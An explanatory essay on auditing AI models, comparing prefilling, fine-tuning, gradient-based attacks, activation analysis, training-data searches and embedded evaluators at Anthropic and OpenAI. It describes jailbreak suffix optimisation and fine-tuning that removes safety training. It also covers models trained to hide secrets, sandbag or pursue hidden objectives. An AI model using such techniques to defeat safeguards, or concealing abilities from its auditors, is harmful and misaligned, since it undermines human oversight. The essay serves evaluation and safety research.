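A small language model acted as the auditor. The researchers told it what kind of secret to look for and allowed it one guess at the gender or the word and five at the instruction. They asked each model for its secret and showed the auditor the reply, along with the output of one technique. For prefilling, they started the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let it continue. In the other technique, they had the model write the *user's* next message, in case it had learned to keep the secret only when writing as the assistant. The paper calls both techniques black-box,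 although many APIs don't allow them.

With these two techniques, the auditor guessed the gender and the coded instruction correctly more than 90% of the time. Random guessing would get the gender right half the time. White-box methods also improved on reading the reply alone, but by less. They included the logit lens, which translates activations from the middle of the model's computation into words, and sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that people can interpret. The researchers think these methods did worse because a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, so the activations often contain no sign of it.

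Almost no method revealed the secret word. Training had strongly suppressed that one English word, and prefilling worked notably better when the researchers also asked for it in another language.

This experiment doesn't show that an auditor with only text would have failed, because each test used a single reply. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a longer conversation might have revealed the secrets. An auditor could, for example, ask the first model what to wear to a wedding. The auditor in the experiment also knew what kind of secret to look for. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave agents the same control without telling them what was wrong with the model, it made almost no difference until a second model supplied varied prompts. Prefilling is therefore probably better for checking a suspicion than for forming one.

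### Fine-tuning

An auditor who can fine-tune a model can test for abilities it doesn't show in normal use. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the underlying ability often remains. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which training on a small number of harmful examples removed a model's safety measures almost entirely. Testing for this matters most for downloadable models, which any user can fine-tune, and less for a chatbot that its users can't fine-tune, unless someone steals the weights.

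The sandbagging game shows the clearest measured gain, since training restored hidden abilities where changes to the prompt had failed. The less training an ability takes to appear, the more likely it is that the model already had it rather than just learned it, because a few examples can teach a model to stop refusing but probably can't teach it much chemistry.

If an auditor fine-tunes a model with poor settings and finds no hidden ability, that is weak evidence that none exists. Casper and colleagues note that fine-tuning needs carefully chosen settings, which developers often find after weeks or months of testing. The developer's code would help auditors choose them, which is one reason the researchers want auditors to have outside-the-box access as well.

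### Weights and activations

With a model's weights, an auditor can calculate gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output. Suppose the auditor wants a string that makes the model comply when added to a request for a poison recipe. An auditor who sees only text can try strings and read the refusals, but one with the weights can calculate which replacement tokens are most likely to make the reply begin with "Sure", test the best candidates, keep the one that works best and repeat. The resulting string often looks like gibberish, so a person writing prompts would be very unlikely to think of it.

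Small auditors can use this method on closed models indirectly, by developing the string on an open model and then trying it on the closed one. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way. A string that works shows that the closed model has the weakness, but the auditor learns little from one that fails, because it was designed for a different model.

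An auditor can also alter a model's activations directly and check whether the model misbehaves. If no small alteration causes a failure, that is stronger evidence of safety than a list of refused prompts, although the supporting research that Casper and colleagues cite comes from image models. A failure found this way may be a false alarm, because there may be no text a user could type that has the same effect.

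Activations might also provide evidence that a model can't behave in a certain way. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users according to their politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, the model would have no basis for treating the two groups differently. The logic is sound, but the test would rarely rule out this behavior in a modern chatbot. A chatbot has to keep track of what the user has said to hold a conversation, so its activations will almost always contain this information, whether or not it flatters anyone.

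The most striking white-box result comes from Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They studied 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, such as believing a false fact or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and recorded the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens. For each of the five positions, they calculated

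average difference = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before fine-tuning)

The differences were related to the fine-tuning even though the web text was not. For the model trained on financial advice, they translated into words such as "stocks", "investments" and "high". When the researchers added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about tripling your risk and buying high-growth stocks.

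GPT-5 then investigated the models. With the activation results, it did more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning. It did over 30 times better at identifying specific details, so the chat-only agents must have hardly ever got those right.

However, Minder and colleagues suspect that these traces are a side effect of training on very uniform examples. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed them, although in some cases the model then learned its purpose less well. Cywiński and colleagues encountered the same problem. In an early draft of their study, they trained the secret-word model without unrelated conversations, and white-box methods appeared unrealistically effective. After they added ten times as much unrelated material, almost no method worked on that model.

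White-box methods may therefore look better on planted failures than they would on failures that arise in ordinary training. But many real products are also fine-tuned on narrow data. If a vendor has fine-tuned an open model on a few thousand conversations about insurance claims, the traces of that training may be just as easy to read.

Even on planted failures, more access sometimes fails to help, and auditors can misread the extra evidence it provides. In the experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, white-box tools slightly reduced the agents' success on the models trained hardest not to confess. The auditors in the sandbagging game had the weights from the start and still accused all three honest models.

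### Training data and documents

With access to the training data, an auditor can search for things that would otherwise be difficult to infer from the model's outputs. For example, the auditor can check whether the data contains a particular novel, benchmark questions, or examples that someone inserted to plant a backdoor or a secret loyalty. Casper and colleagues cite two studies that found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked in widely used datasets. A search can still miss reworded text, and the auditor has to trust that the developer has handed over all the data.

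In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a contest to find a model's hidden objective, and the outcome supports the case for more access. But the successful team had both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell which made the difference. The API-only team's failure is also weak evidence of how often such teams would succeed, since we would see it half the time even if they had an even chance of finding the objective.

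Documents can show whether a company has good grounds for its conclusions. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, used non-public material to review the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about risk. One problem was a survey about how people used the model, which provided little evidence because of its sample size and the wording and framing of its questions.

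Private documents can also differ from public ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. It considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, though a factor above 2 also seemed plausible to it. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

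This mattered because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. "Less than 2" was literally consistent with the company's estimate, but a reader of the public version could not tell how close to 2 the estimate was.

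### A place inside the company

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, gives three reasons for evaluators to work inside AI companies instead of testing finished models. A model may do harm while the company is using it internally, long before release. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may recognize that it is being tested. Apollo argues that tests of the final model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

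METR's work at Anthropic produced a finding that no number of queries could have provided. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was accelerating the company's research. The team reviewed test results for released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

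An outsider could plot the scores of Anthropic's released models over time and might notice them rising faster. But the outsider would not know how good the unreleased models were, or whether the improvement came from AI, more staff or more computing power. METR had data on all three, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

Even so, the estimate is imprecise. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a main benchmark result of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the result to 1.4. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, so the assessment took roughly 27 person-weeks, about 14 times the labor available to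 the reference auditor.

Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also can't check most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR reports that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion.

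### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't publish some safety-relevant information because it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, but evaluators can examine it and publish their conclusions. Anthropic also wants evaluators to be independent, which rules out holding shares in the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied equipment and workspace for six people but kept the right to require some redactions.

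A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations for its own program: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their assignments are narrower. For example, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will analyze models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The table compares three of the arrangements. Its details on the two at OpenAI come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

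| Evaluator | Team or duration | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Employee-like access, including internal tools | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training checkpoints and data, monitoring records, and researchers | OpenAI can request redactions. Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
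| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected safety tests, and transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

Under the restriction on internal-only models, if Transluce finds that such a model deceives its users, it can tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the complete report, but it can't tell the public. A published version that mentions no problems with internal models therefore shouldn't reassure readers.

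OpenAI also approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Other terms protect Transluce's independence. Transluce accepts no payment, has editorial control of its report, and will publish which requests OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's program as much more restrictive. Transluce itself rejects the comparison with employee-level access. The program also falls short of what the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, requested in September. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the coalition wanted evaluators to have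 the same access as a company's internal assessors, freedom to publish, access to the board and protection from retaliation.

Embedded evaluators learn much more than outsiders, but outsiders can't repeat their work. Readers have to trust METR's estimate unless Anthropic agrees to let in a second team. In contrast, anyone can repeat a black-box audit by sending the same prompts for a few dollars, at least until the provider changes the model.

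### What a small auditor can get today

A small auditor is unlikely to work inside Anthropic, but can often get more than text from an API. Some providers return log-probabilities, and a few still allow prefilling. An auditor should check for both before planning an audit, because they affect which tests are affordable. A business customer can also ask for internal test reports and records of past decisions before signing a contract, when the vendor has the most reason to agree, and a regulator may be able to demand them.

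An auditor can get white-box access to an open-weight model without anyone's permission. The main cost is hardware. At two bytes per weight, a model with 9 billion parameters takes up about 18 gigabytes and fits on a high-end consumer graphics card. A model with 70 billion takes up about 140 gigabytes, so most small auditors would have to rent a server.

If a vendor built its product by fine-tuning an open model, the original model is already public, so the auditor needs only the fine-tuned weights to compare activations before and after fine-tuning, as Minder and colleagues did. A vendor that refuses to hand over the weights might agree to run the comparison itself under supervision. Casper and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for larger developers, in which the auditor would write and debug tests on a mock model and the developer would run them on the real one, so the weights would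 never leave the developer's servers.

Open models also let auditors measure how well their methods work. Sheshadri et al. and Cywiński et al. have released their altered models, so an auditor can practice on models whose failures are already known. Suppose a colleague hands over 14 models with planted behaviors and 14 with harmless fine-tuning, without saying which is which. If the auditor finds 5 of the 14 planted behaviors, the 95% confidence interval for the method's power runs from about 13% to 65%. If none of the harmless models triggers an alarm, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 19%.

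If the reference auditor spread its 80 hours of staff time across the 28 models, it would have just under three hours for each and none left for the real audit. It would make more sense for several small organizations to share the work and publish the results, since they would all use much the same methods.
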